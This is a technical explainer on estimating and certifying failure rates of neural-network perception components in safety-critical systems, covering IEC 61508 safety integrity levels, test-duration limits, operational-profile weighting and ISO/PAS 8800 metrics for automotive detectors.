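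The simplest way to convert an error probability per decision into a failure rate per hour is to multiply it by the number of decisions per hour. A camera system that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. The top of the SIL 2 band is one dangerous failure per million hours, so the permitted probability of error is 10⁻⁶ / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision. A detector that gives the right answer 99.99 per cent of the time would make 3.6 errors an hour at the same decision rate.

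Most errors aren't dangerous, but this conversion counts them all as if they were. A detector may miss someone walking away from the road, or miss a pedestrian in one image and find her in the next, a tenth of a second later. If only one error in 1,000 could lead to harm, the permitted probability of error would be 1,000 times higher. But the developers would need evidence for that fraction, which depends on the speed of the car, the brakes and the behaviour of pedestrians as well as on the network.

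The conversion also treats errors as independent, counting each one as a separate failure. Successive images are nearly identical, so errors come in runs. If a detector misses the same person in 100 successive images, counting every image gives 100 failures when there was only one dangerous event.

In other calculations, assuming independence makes the system look far too safe. Suppose a car hits someone only if the detector misses that person in ten images in a row, and the detector misses 5 per cent of people in any one image. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten misses is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the detector recognises each person in either all ten images or none, the probability is 5 per cent. Real detectors lie somewhere in between, and the error rate per image isn't enough to work out where.

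Counting encounters makes more sense than counting decisions, because each encounter may involve dozens of images and only the final result matters. If someone steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours of driving, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows the system to miss one such encounter in 1,000. For rarely used functions, IEC 61508 itself sets the limit per demand, at one failure in 100 for SIL 2. That is 360 million times the error rate per decision that the first calculation permitted for the same level.

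Some of this difference is justified, because a weak detector has few opportunities to do harm when demands are rare. But a per-demand figure covers only failures to act when a person is present. False detections can happen in any image, whether or not it contains a person, so if braking for a person who isn't there is also dangerous, the developers need a second limit, expressed per hour.

### How long a failure-free test would take

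A manufacturer could run the system and wait for dangerous failures instead of analysing the model. If these failures occur independently at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The manufacturer can reject a rate of λ or higher with 95 per cent confidence if it sees no failures and this probability is at most 0.05, so T must be at least ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

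| Level | Upper limit per hour | Errors per decision, at 10 a second | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁵ (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁶ (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁷ (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁸ (34,000 years) |

Braband and Schäbe also give 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4, but they give 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1, where the upper edge of the band requires 3 × 10⁵ hours. Their SIL 1 figure is the time needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, where SIL 2 begins. As a result, their figures for SIL 1 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

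The hours in the table assume that the learned component may use the whole budget. If it gets half, the test takes twice as long. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, even if the failure was just bad luck.

Ten thousand copies running day and night would accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in less than three and a half years. They would all have to run the same version of the network, and retraining would reset the count to zero unless the developers could show that the old results still applied. The copies would also have to encounter different situations, because ten thousand cameras pointed at the same empty conveyor belt provide little more evidence than one.

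Tests per demand are much shorter. By the same formula, SIL 2 requires about 300 successful demands and SIL 4 about 30,000. The demands have to be separate events, so 300 images of one pedestrian crossing the road don't count as 300 demands. The IEC's draft volume on techniques has tables for both kinds of test.

Braband and Schäbe conclude that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, so they turn to analysing the model. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, describes a similar problem for software. The failure rates expected of life-critical systems can be as low as around 10⁻⁹ per hour, and demonstrating that rate with a single system would take more than 300,000 years of failure-free testing. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling frequency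 of failures as programmers repair a system, also need too much testing.

Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several programs written by different teams. Engineers can multiply the programs' failure probabilities only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would again take an impossible amount of testing. The objection applies equally to combining several neural networks.

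Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who starts with no particular opinion about a system's failure rate. After the system has run for T hours without failing, this observer should put the probability that it survives another t hours at T/(T + t). The system therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again, and after ten failure-free years, the probability of another hundred is one in eleven. The observer can justify much greater confidence only with strong reasons for it from before the test.

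### Using evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini later helped to develop, addresses this last point. Bayesian methods combine a belief held before a test with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers rarely have good grounds for one. The conservative version needs only a much simpler statement, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than ε". It then uses the distribution consistent with that statement that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

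Let λ be the limit that the engineers want to demonstrate, ε a lower rate that they hope the system achieves, and θ their initial confidence that it does. The least favourable distribution places θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above λ. After T hours without failure, confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λT)).

For SIL 4, λ is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the engineers start 90 per cent sure that the true rate is ten times lower, they need about 8.3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours to reach 95 per cent confidence, which is 9,500 years instead of 34,000. At SIL 2, the same prior confidence reduces the test from 340 years to 95, and a fleet of 100 machines could complete that in a year. Engineers who start 95 per cent sure need no test. Those who start only 50 per cent sure need slightly more time than in the standard calculation, because the method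 assigns all their doubt to the failure rate that is hardest to rule out by testing.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They argued that earlier estimates of the necessary mileage had ignored what engineers know before a car reaches the road, and that this knowledge could substantially reduce the mileage if the design justifies it.

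This answers part of the 1993 objection. Evidence from design and analysis can shorten a test considerably, and engineers must state in the calculation how much they rely on it. But that evidence must already support a rate well below the target, so much of the proof has to come before testing. A pedestrian detector has no complete specification or traceable code to supply such evidence. With a short program, it also helps greatly to start from a high probability that there are no faults at all, but the detector's developers cannot plausibly do this because its ordinary test results already contain errors.

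### Whether the errors are random

Braband and Schäbe count a network's errors against the budget for random failures because they think the software itself behaves randomly. But a fixed network's errors are systematic. Their own classifier always gives the same answer for the same value of X, so the only randomness is in which object comes next.

Programming mistakes are systematic too, so being systematic doesn't by itself set AI errors apart. In its 2025 draft of the software part, IEC keeps the convention that meeting all the requirements counts as meeting the failure target, although the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". This convention is hard to apply to learned components because so many of the required methods don't fit them. Their errors are also frequent enough to measure, whereas a well-tested brake controller may have no known errors.

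Regulators haven't resolved the inconsistency either. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, described a dispute among the engineers drafting AI guidance for aviation. The European aviation regulator, EASA, accepted failure rates for machine-learning models, and Pai thought this contradicted EASA's position that software has no failure rate.

It is reasonable to count a network's errors as if they were random, provided that the count comes from a representative sample of the situations in which it will be used. The resulting error rate can go into a failure budget, because adding the rates of the parts gives an upper limit for the whole even if the failures are related. Multiplying the probabilities, however, requires the failures to be independent. A second relay makes a circuit much safer because two relays from the same factory will rarely wear out in the same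 hour, but a second copy of a network doesn't add this protection because it will miss the same hand in the same image.

Developers still have to build the network rigorously, even when they have measured its error rate. If neither the training pictures nor the test pictures show gloves, the measured rate will be too low, and adding more pictures from the same source will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. A relay's catalogue rate holds for any machine that keeps within the rated temperature and load, but a network's error rate holds only for its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. If a factory issues gloves to its workers, that profile changes and the measured rate no longer holds, even though the network is the same.

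## Estimating a classifier's failure probability from its operational profile

If a factory issues gloves to its workers, engineers can predict the network's new error rate from how often each kind of input occurs and how often the network gets it wrong. The test-set accuracy that developers report doesn't include either figure. It is the share of right answers on one collection of pictures, which developers often balance so that every category is well represented, including those that are rare in use.

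The mix of inputs can greatly change the estimated failure probability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites two reading tests on which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 and 55.2 per cent. A user would get right answers 87 per cent of the time if nine in ten of their questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, but only 59 per cent of the time if those proportions were reversed.

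Zhao compares the problem to learning to drive. In lessons, an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that the pupil does badly, so the number of mistakes is a poor guide to how often the pupil will make one on the road. Much testing of neural networks is similar, in that researchers search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that many of these would hardly ever occur in use. Counting faults is also a poor guide, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every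 five years would prevent ten in the same period.

Testing a classifier on pictures drawn at random from real use would give an unbiased estimate of its failure probability, but demonstrating a low error rate takes a great many pictures. With fewer pictures, it helps to know how the network handles altered versions of each one, which an ordinary test doesn't show because it records only one answer per picture. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) took a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and allowed every pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 42 per cent of the altered versions. For a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, the figure was below one in 10¹⁸, although the permitted changes were three times as large.

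### The weighted sum

The failure probability λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. Because a fixed network's errors are systematic, λ is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the same definition for aircraft, with the example of a camera that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. Pai derives a limit of two failures in 10,000 flights from the hazard analysis, even though losing the warning is classed as only a minor failure.

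Nobody can test every possible image. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into m small cells and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong.

Suppose the hands in front of a blade-guard camera fall into four cells. Real cells would be far smaller. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate.

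| Cell | Share of hands | Miss rate in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand, good light | 70% ± 2 | 0.1% ± 0.05 | 0.07% |
| Bare hand, poor light | 20% ± 2 | 0.5% ± 0.2 | 0.10% |
| Gloved hand, good light | 9% ± 1 | 2% ± 0.5 | 0.18% |
| Gloved hand, poor light | 1% ± 0.5 | 30% ± 5 | 0.30% |
| All hands | 100% | | 0.65% |

The camera misses 0.65 per cent of hands. A test set with equal numbers from each cell would give a miss rate of about 8 per cent. Gloved hands in poor light make up 1 per cent of all hands but nearly half of the misses. If new rules raise their share to 10 per cent, at the expense of bare hands in good light, the overall miss rate λ rises to 3.3 per cent. Engineers can calculate this without another test as long as the miss rate within each cell stays the same.

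To find the uncertainty of λ, they add up a variance for each cell. If V stands for the variance of an estimate, which is its standard error squared, the cell contributes

λᵢ²V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ²V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ)V(λᵢ).

The total variance corresponds to a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. Adding 1.96 standard errors to the estimate gives an upper bound of 1.0 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about one figure, the share of gloved hands in poor light.

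### Filling in the numbers

Dong and colleagues demonstrate their method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, similar to the one at the end of Braband and Schäbe's proposal. The task is to sort points in a unit square into two classes.

The cells have to be small enough that everything in a cell has the same true label. Earlier research found that pictures of different classes in common image collections always differ by some minimum amount. Dong and colleagues estimate this separation from the available data and make the cells smaller than that, which in the challenge gives 62,500 squares with sides of 0.004. If a cell still contains points of both classes, they count everything in it as an error. The separation is only an estimate, so a new picture could be closer to another class than any before it. Zhao, who also worked on the cell model, now stresses that a small distance between two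 images does not alone prove that they have the same label.

To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, Dong and colleagues place a bell-shaped bump on every data point and add the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. This works only if the data contain inputs in the same proportions as real use, which they admit is often untrue of training data. Developers can instead use recordings from earlier products, or simulations that experts have reweighted. Neither source needs labels, so both are much cheaper to collect than test data.

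To estimate the error rate within a cell, the computer draws random points and counts how many the network gets wrong. It treats all points in the cell as equally likely, although real variation, such as a change in the light, may follow another pattern. The true label comes from data points in the cell, but many cells have none. For those cells, the method takes the network's majority answer as correct, assuming that the network beats random guessing in every cell. This is the weakest step, because if a network mistakes every gloved hand in such a cell for a cloth, its answers all agree and the method records no errors.

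The last step adds up the cells as if all the estimates were independent, which Dong and colleagues concede is hard to justify. In the challenge, each bump has a spread of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so the estimated frequencies of neighbouring cells rise and fall together. The formula therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

### Results and computing cost

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the challenge and to two other sets of points, one sparse and one dense.

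| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate of λ | Upper bound, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 1.6% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.8% |

In the challenge, the estimate is higher than the unweighted average because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where points are also most common. The upper bounds in the last column are calculated by applying the formula to the published variances. They differ from the published bounds, which are barely above the estimates (0.4899 per cent for the challenge). The published bounds add 1.96 times the variance, but the formula requires 1.96 times its square root.

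The gap between the first and third columns is harder to explain. If the test points were representative of use, the ordinary test error would be an unbiased estimate of λ, yet for the sparse points it is almost ten times higher than λ. Dong and colleagues take the low error rates within cells as a sign that the network is robust. Another possible reason is that sparse data leave many empty cells, where the network's outputs are in effect checked against its own predictions.

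Images have far too many dimensions for a complete grid. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and even splitting each pixel's range in two would give about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues instead trained a second network to compress each picture to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They estimated the profile from the compressed data, turned the points back into pictures, and tested the neighbourhood of each picture in a sample. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whose training uses pictures altered to fool the network.

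| Network | Ordinary test error | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds, so which network is better depends on the measure. A buyer should prefer the adversarially trained network only if the camera will produce the kind of pixel changes that the method samples.

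The method needs a moderate amount of computation. Testing one neighbourhood took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. The estimates in the table used 70,000 and 25,000 neighbourhoods respectively. Testing these one after another would take about 8 hours for MNIST and 47 hours for CIFAR-10.

A greater worry is how much the estimate depends on the choice of cells. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier version of the method, which divided up the compressed space and tested the 170,000 most frequent cells. It put λ at 3.7 per cent, 77 times the later estimate, for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors as the ordinary one above. On the scale for rarely used functions, the earlier estimate falls in the SIL 1 band and the later one in SIL 3.

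Dong and colleagues also tried the method on robots. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, and adversarial training improved its estimated reliability. For a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs, adversarial training cut average precision, a common score for detectors, from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and so lower reliability. On a medical decision tree with only 11 inputs, the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples. They did not similarly check the estimates for the image networks against errors counted in later use.

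### Inputs unlike the training data

The image version tests only inputs close to pictures that developers already have. A camera will also capture images unlike anything in the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, proposes a separate kind of safety integrity level for these. Certifiers would define degrees of unfamiliarity, from "in-distribution" through "near" and "somewhat" to "very far" out of distribution. They would then estimate how often each degree occurs and set an acceptable failure rate for it.

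Lohn wanted to know whether networks are brittle, meaning that they work well up to some limit and then break down. He altered 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked areas, and applied each change at ten strengths. He then tested five well-known networks on the altered photographs without retraining them.

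Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though with one kind of blur it levelled off well above random guessing. Many small blocked patches, similar to falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same share of the picture. The networks also had different weaknesses. Inception handled noise comparatively well but brightness changes badly, while VGG-16 and VGG-19 were fairly stable when the brightness changed. A single score for unfamiliar inputs would hide these differences.

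Lohn also drew on published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 3.1 per cent of words wrong on one set of newspaper text read aloud, compared with 5.0 per cent for people. In real background noise, its error rate was 21.6 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for people. Lohn did not compare networks with people on images, so his view that networks decline at a rate not starkly different from humans has less support there. A gradual decline is also not evidence of safety. Lohn points out that even on familiar images, the best networks failed far more often than is acceptable in critical systems.

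Lohn's proposal is in effect the same weighted sum with a few very large cells. Suppose one input in 1,000 is very far from the training data and the network gets half of those wrong. These errors alone contribute 0.05 per cent to λ, five times the SIL 4 limit for a rarely used function. Lohn sets no acceptable failure rates and leaves open how to measure the distance between an input and the training data. He suggests that certifiers may have to rely on judgement, as they do for severity and controllability in cars.

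Later work has filled in parts of this scheme. Experiments by Hu, Salay and colleagues on frost and blur give certifiers a way to base the limits on human performance, at least for changes they can generate on a computer. Zhao adds that developers need to know how often each variation occurs in use, as well as whether it preserves the right answer. When the frequencies are uncertain, he suggests taking the worst result over a set of plausible distributions.

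Some engineers would rather have the system detect unfamiliar inputs and switch to a safe mode. This works for a machine that can stop, but Lohn gives the counterexample of a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger, which has to swerve or keep going even when its computer doesn't recognise the scene.

### Changing and rare conditions

An estimated profile goes out of date. Developers can update it from the camera's recordings and use statistical tests to detect sudden changes. If they have not retrained the network, they can then reweight the existing cells. Zhao recommends stating, with every reliability claim, the version and conditions it covers and the changes that call for a new assessment.

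A long record without failures can mislead even if the network hasn't changed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, used conservative Bayesian inference to assess a hypothetical safety monitor in a self-driving car. When they allowed some doubt about whether successive decisions were independent, confidence in the monitor first rose with each failure-free decision but eventually fell towards zero. A long failure-free record may mean that the monitor is reliable, or only that the car stayed in easy conditions. They also found that the evidence can look much stronger than it is if misses and false alarms aren't recorded separately.

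Rare conditions are the hardest to handle because their frequency is so uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language models, uses a usage log to estimate each cell's share of the profile as a range instead of a single figure. If m of the M inputs in the log belong to a cell, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to what the assessor doesn't know, often 1 or 2. If a log of 100 hands contains no gloved hand in poor light, and s = 2, that cell's share could be anything from zero to about 2 per cent. At a miss rate of 30 per cent, the cell could increase λ by as much as 0.6 percentage points, which is about the total for all four cells in the earlier example.

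Developers can also assume the worst about untested cells. If the tested cells cover 99 per cent of use and the developers count everything else as an error, λ is at least 1 per cent, which is already the SIL 2 limit for a rarely used function. Developers can stage as many pictures of gloved hands in poor light as they need to measure the miss rate precisely, and weight the results to match real use. But they can't learn from staged pictures how often workers will put a gloved hand near the blade in poor light.

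## ISO/PAS 8800: from a car's safety requirement to metrics for a detector

An estimate of how often a detector fails is useful only if engineers also know how often it is allowed to fail. In a car, that limit has to come from what the vehicle must do, such as stopping at a stop sign. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on deriving such limits in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO uses when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready.

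ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards to parts that use AI. The first, ISO 26262, covers faults and assumes that the intended function is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with potholes. If no requirement tells the car to slow down for a bad road surface, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction under ISO 26262. The second, ISO 21448, covers functions that are inadequate without being faulty, because of either a gap in the specification, as with the pothole, or a performance limit, such as a camera dazzled by a low sun.

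ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a life cycle for data sets, and guidance on testing and on monitoring cars in use. It also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. The vehicle's engineers still do the hazard analysis and pass safety requirements to the AI developers, who then build an assurance case for their part. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates the charge of a car battery. The trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional code that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262.

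### What an ASIL demands of an AI component

The scope, introduction and contents of ISO/PAS 8800 include no separate ASIL for AI. An ordinary ASIL can still apply to an AI component, because a safety requirement inherits the ASIL of the hazard it addresses.

The ASIL's requirements depend on the kind of failure. Developers must fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic" systematic faults, such as a programming error in the code that runs the network. Hawkins (2025) restates this requirement in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example from the British standards body BSI. A higher ASIL requires more rigour and, as Salako and Muhammad note, greater independence in the assurance work.

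No such scale applies to a network that misses a stop sign when nothing is broken. Developers must justify their AI safety requirements, test against them with clear pass criteria, and report any conditions in which the network doesn't meet them. None of the requirements Hawkins lists for this work gets stricter as the ASIL rises, and his worked example never mentions an ASIL. So when a supplier calls a detector "ASIL B", the claim may be well supported for its chip and code without limiting how many people the detector may miss.

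A component without an ASIL can also be dangerous. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software may mistake a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and wrongly offer the function. They rate this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary good practice. ISO 21448 still calls for a further risk assessment, because severity and controllability are both above zero. They conclude that every AI perception component needs this analysis, whatever its rating.

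A monitor like the one Morikawa and Matsubara proposed can sometimes mean that the AI component does not need a high safety level. In the battery system, a conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor must be able to handle every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

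### BSI's stop-sign detector

Hawkins follows one requirement from the vehicle down to the test results. The vehicle is a self-driving car that uses a network to find traffic signs in its camera images.

| Stage | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A limited number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI safety requirements | Correct detection in 95% of frames with a stop sign within 80 m, and a position within 1.2 m of the true one |
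| Requirements for the network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and for partly hidden or damaged signs |
| Data requirements | Equal numbers of images of each sign, and images of every viable combination of conditions |
| Verification | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5 |

To get from the first row to the second, engineers need to know how many stop signs the car will pass, how many frames the software needs to recognise one, and how much distance the car needs to stop. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres from just under 80 km/h, so a faster road would need a longer distance. Hawkins names these factors but gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, so readers can't check whether 95 per cent of frames is enough. A detector could meet that requirement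 by missing one stop sign in 20 in every frame and detecting the others in every frame, but it would then miss five signs in 1,000 miles if the car passed 100.

Another requirement limits false detections. Its wording is unclear, but it probably means that the detector must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of the frames without one. At ten frames a second, this would permit one false stop sign every ten seconds on average. Other software, such as a check against a map, would have to filter out these false detections.

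The next step replaces these requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which combines recall, precision (the share of detections that are correct) and the fit of the boxes on a scale from 0 to 1. Hawkins requires developers to justify that the chosen limit satisfies all the requirements above it, but he gives no calculation for his limit of 0.90. The score alone cannot guarantee the 95 per cent. A detector that makes no false detections and draws perfect boxes would score 0.90 if it found the stop sign in only 90 per cent of frames at every setting.

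The data consist of about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign from German roads. The developers removed signs that British roads don't have, merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class and used only some of the many speed-limit signs. The list of conditions has four strengths of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare and three each for daylight, obstruction and damage. These make 1,728 combinations for each kind of sign, or about 74,000 in total, which is more than the number of images. Even if many combinations are not viable, real photographs are unlikely to cover the rest. The developers found too few images of heavy rain. They added artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

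People who had not worked on the network assembled the verification data and added difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. The developers then increased an artificial haze until the score fell below 0.90, which happened above a setting of 0.5. They wanted to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The test doesn't show this, because the haze setting isn't a visibility in metres and nobody tested drivers on the same images. Experiments like those of Hu, Salay and colleagues on frost and blur could supply the comparison with drivers. If the network does worse than a competent driver, the vehicle's engineers can restrict the car to thinner fog.

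### How much a recall of 98 per cent proves

Hawkins compares measured scores directly with their limits, although every measured score is an estimate. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* shows how to allow for this. In its example, a car switches automated driving off when its network recognises a construction sign. The network recognises 470 of the 480 signs in a test, a recall of 97.9 per cent.

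If p is the measured recall and n the number of signs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval, the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For this test, the interval is 96.2 to 98.9 per cent, and Fraunhofer IKS also uses 96 per cent as a cautious estimate. The network would therefore pass a requirement of 95 per cent but not yet one of 97 per cent, even though its measured recall is higher. With the same recall, the developers would need about 1,330 signs to raise the lower limit to 97 per cent.

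The formula assumes that the 480 results are independent, that the labels are right and that the test resembles real use. The table shows what happens to the result if one of these assumptions fails.

| Assumption about the test | Recall |
|---|---|
| 480 independent images | 97.9% (interval 96.2% to 98.9%) |
| Ten frames each of 48 signs, with each sign found or missed in all ten | 97.9% (interval 89.1% to 99.6%) |
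| Labellers overlooked ten more signs, and so did the network | 95.9% |
| 48 of the signs were at night, with six of the misses, but in use 30% are at night | 95.6% |

A larger test of the same kind would not correct the errors in the last two rows. Relabelling a sample of the images would reveal the overlooked signs, and recordings from real journeys would show how many signs cars pass at night.

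Fraunhofer IKS also considers calibration, meaning how well the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Although the calibration is very good, including it lowers the cautious estimate from 96 to about 95 per cent. The reduction is more an allowance for uncertainty than a correction, because the network's confidence can't change how many of the 480 signs it recognised. Herd and Burton (2024) developed the method in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, where their experiments showed that using a single figure for a metric tends to overestimate performance.

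### What the main metrics measure

Recall, even when measured exactly, covers only one way a detector can cause an accident. Developers therefore combine it with other metrics, each of which also leaves out some kinds of failure.

| Metric | Hazard it tracks | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The detector misses someone in an image | The few misses may all concern people in front of the car |
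| Misses over consecutive frames | The car reacts too late because someone stays undetected | Even a short run is too long if the person is very close |
| Errors weighted by distance or collision risk | The detector misses someone the car could hit | The weights depend on a prediction of where people will go |
| Calibration of confidence | The car acts on a wrong answer given with high confidence | A network can be well calibrated and never find a rare object |
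| Robustness | The detector fails in fog, rain or glare | Artificial fog may differ from real fog |

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive limits for consecutive frames for a car that keeps itself in its lane on a US highway at 112 km/h. The probability that the car leaves the safe part of the road must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Perception errors of more than 0.66 metres in the car's position that last longer than 143 frames may account for up to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this. The other limits imply 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last about 1.4 seconds. For the network itself, the team requires a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

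The chain is more explicit than BSI's, but one large step still rests on judgement. The team calculated that at least 97.3 per cent of the network's answers had to be right, then relaxed this to 88.9 per cent, which allows four times as many errors. They justify the change by citing other safeguards in the car and test results, but give no calculation. They also require developers to eliminate any failure they can reproduce. Since all of a fixed network's mistakes are reproducible, this rule, taken literally, would allow no errors.

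Shahbeigi and colleagues also want the severity of each error to influence the limits, so that missing a pedestrian in the car's path counts for more than missing one on the pavement. This weighting can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in the car's path. Detector A misses 20 people, including 15 in the path, and detector B misses 60, including 3 in the path. A has the better overall recall, 98 per cent against 94, but B finds 97 per cent of the people in the path and A only 85. B isn't safer in every situation, though, because a child on the pavement can run into the road a second later. The case study derives requirements without comparing real detectors, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

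The usual measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and Fraunhofer's network scores 0.004 for construction signs. If 0.4 per cent of the images in a test showed such a sign, a network could also score 0.004, and be perfectly calibrated, without ever reporting one. It would only have to give every image a 0.4 per cent chance of showing a sign.

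### Whether the document should set thresholds

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project sets figures like these itself. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), of the assessment company exida, welcomes the freedom this gives companies to develop their own techniques, but notes that there is no agreement yet on how to show that the risk is acceptably low. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) find that it is often unclear how the metrics relate to safety requirements and how developers should choose target values.

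ISO says in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that detailed requirements are impossible because applications vary widely and the technology changes fast. Developers should instead make a separate safety argument for each project. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) regard this approach as a strength and recommend the document as an interim solution for other industries.

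Lane keeping supports ISO's reply. Werling and colleagues describe a system with an attentive driver, in which a simple limiter prevents violent steering and the driver corrects gentle drifting. They give one drifting failure in 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate. The York team's limit for a car leaving the safe part of the road is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 100,000 times stricter, so no single recall threshold for lane detectors would suit both limits.

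But the reply doesn't explain why the evidence has no grades. The ASIL of a brake controller also depends on the vehicle function, yet once engineers have determined the ASIL, ISO 26262 recommends particular methods and sets hardware targets for the stricter levels. A later edition of ISO/PAS 8800 could similarly set the confidence level and the rules for counting independent test events for networks at each ASIL, and let each project set the required recall.

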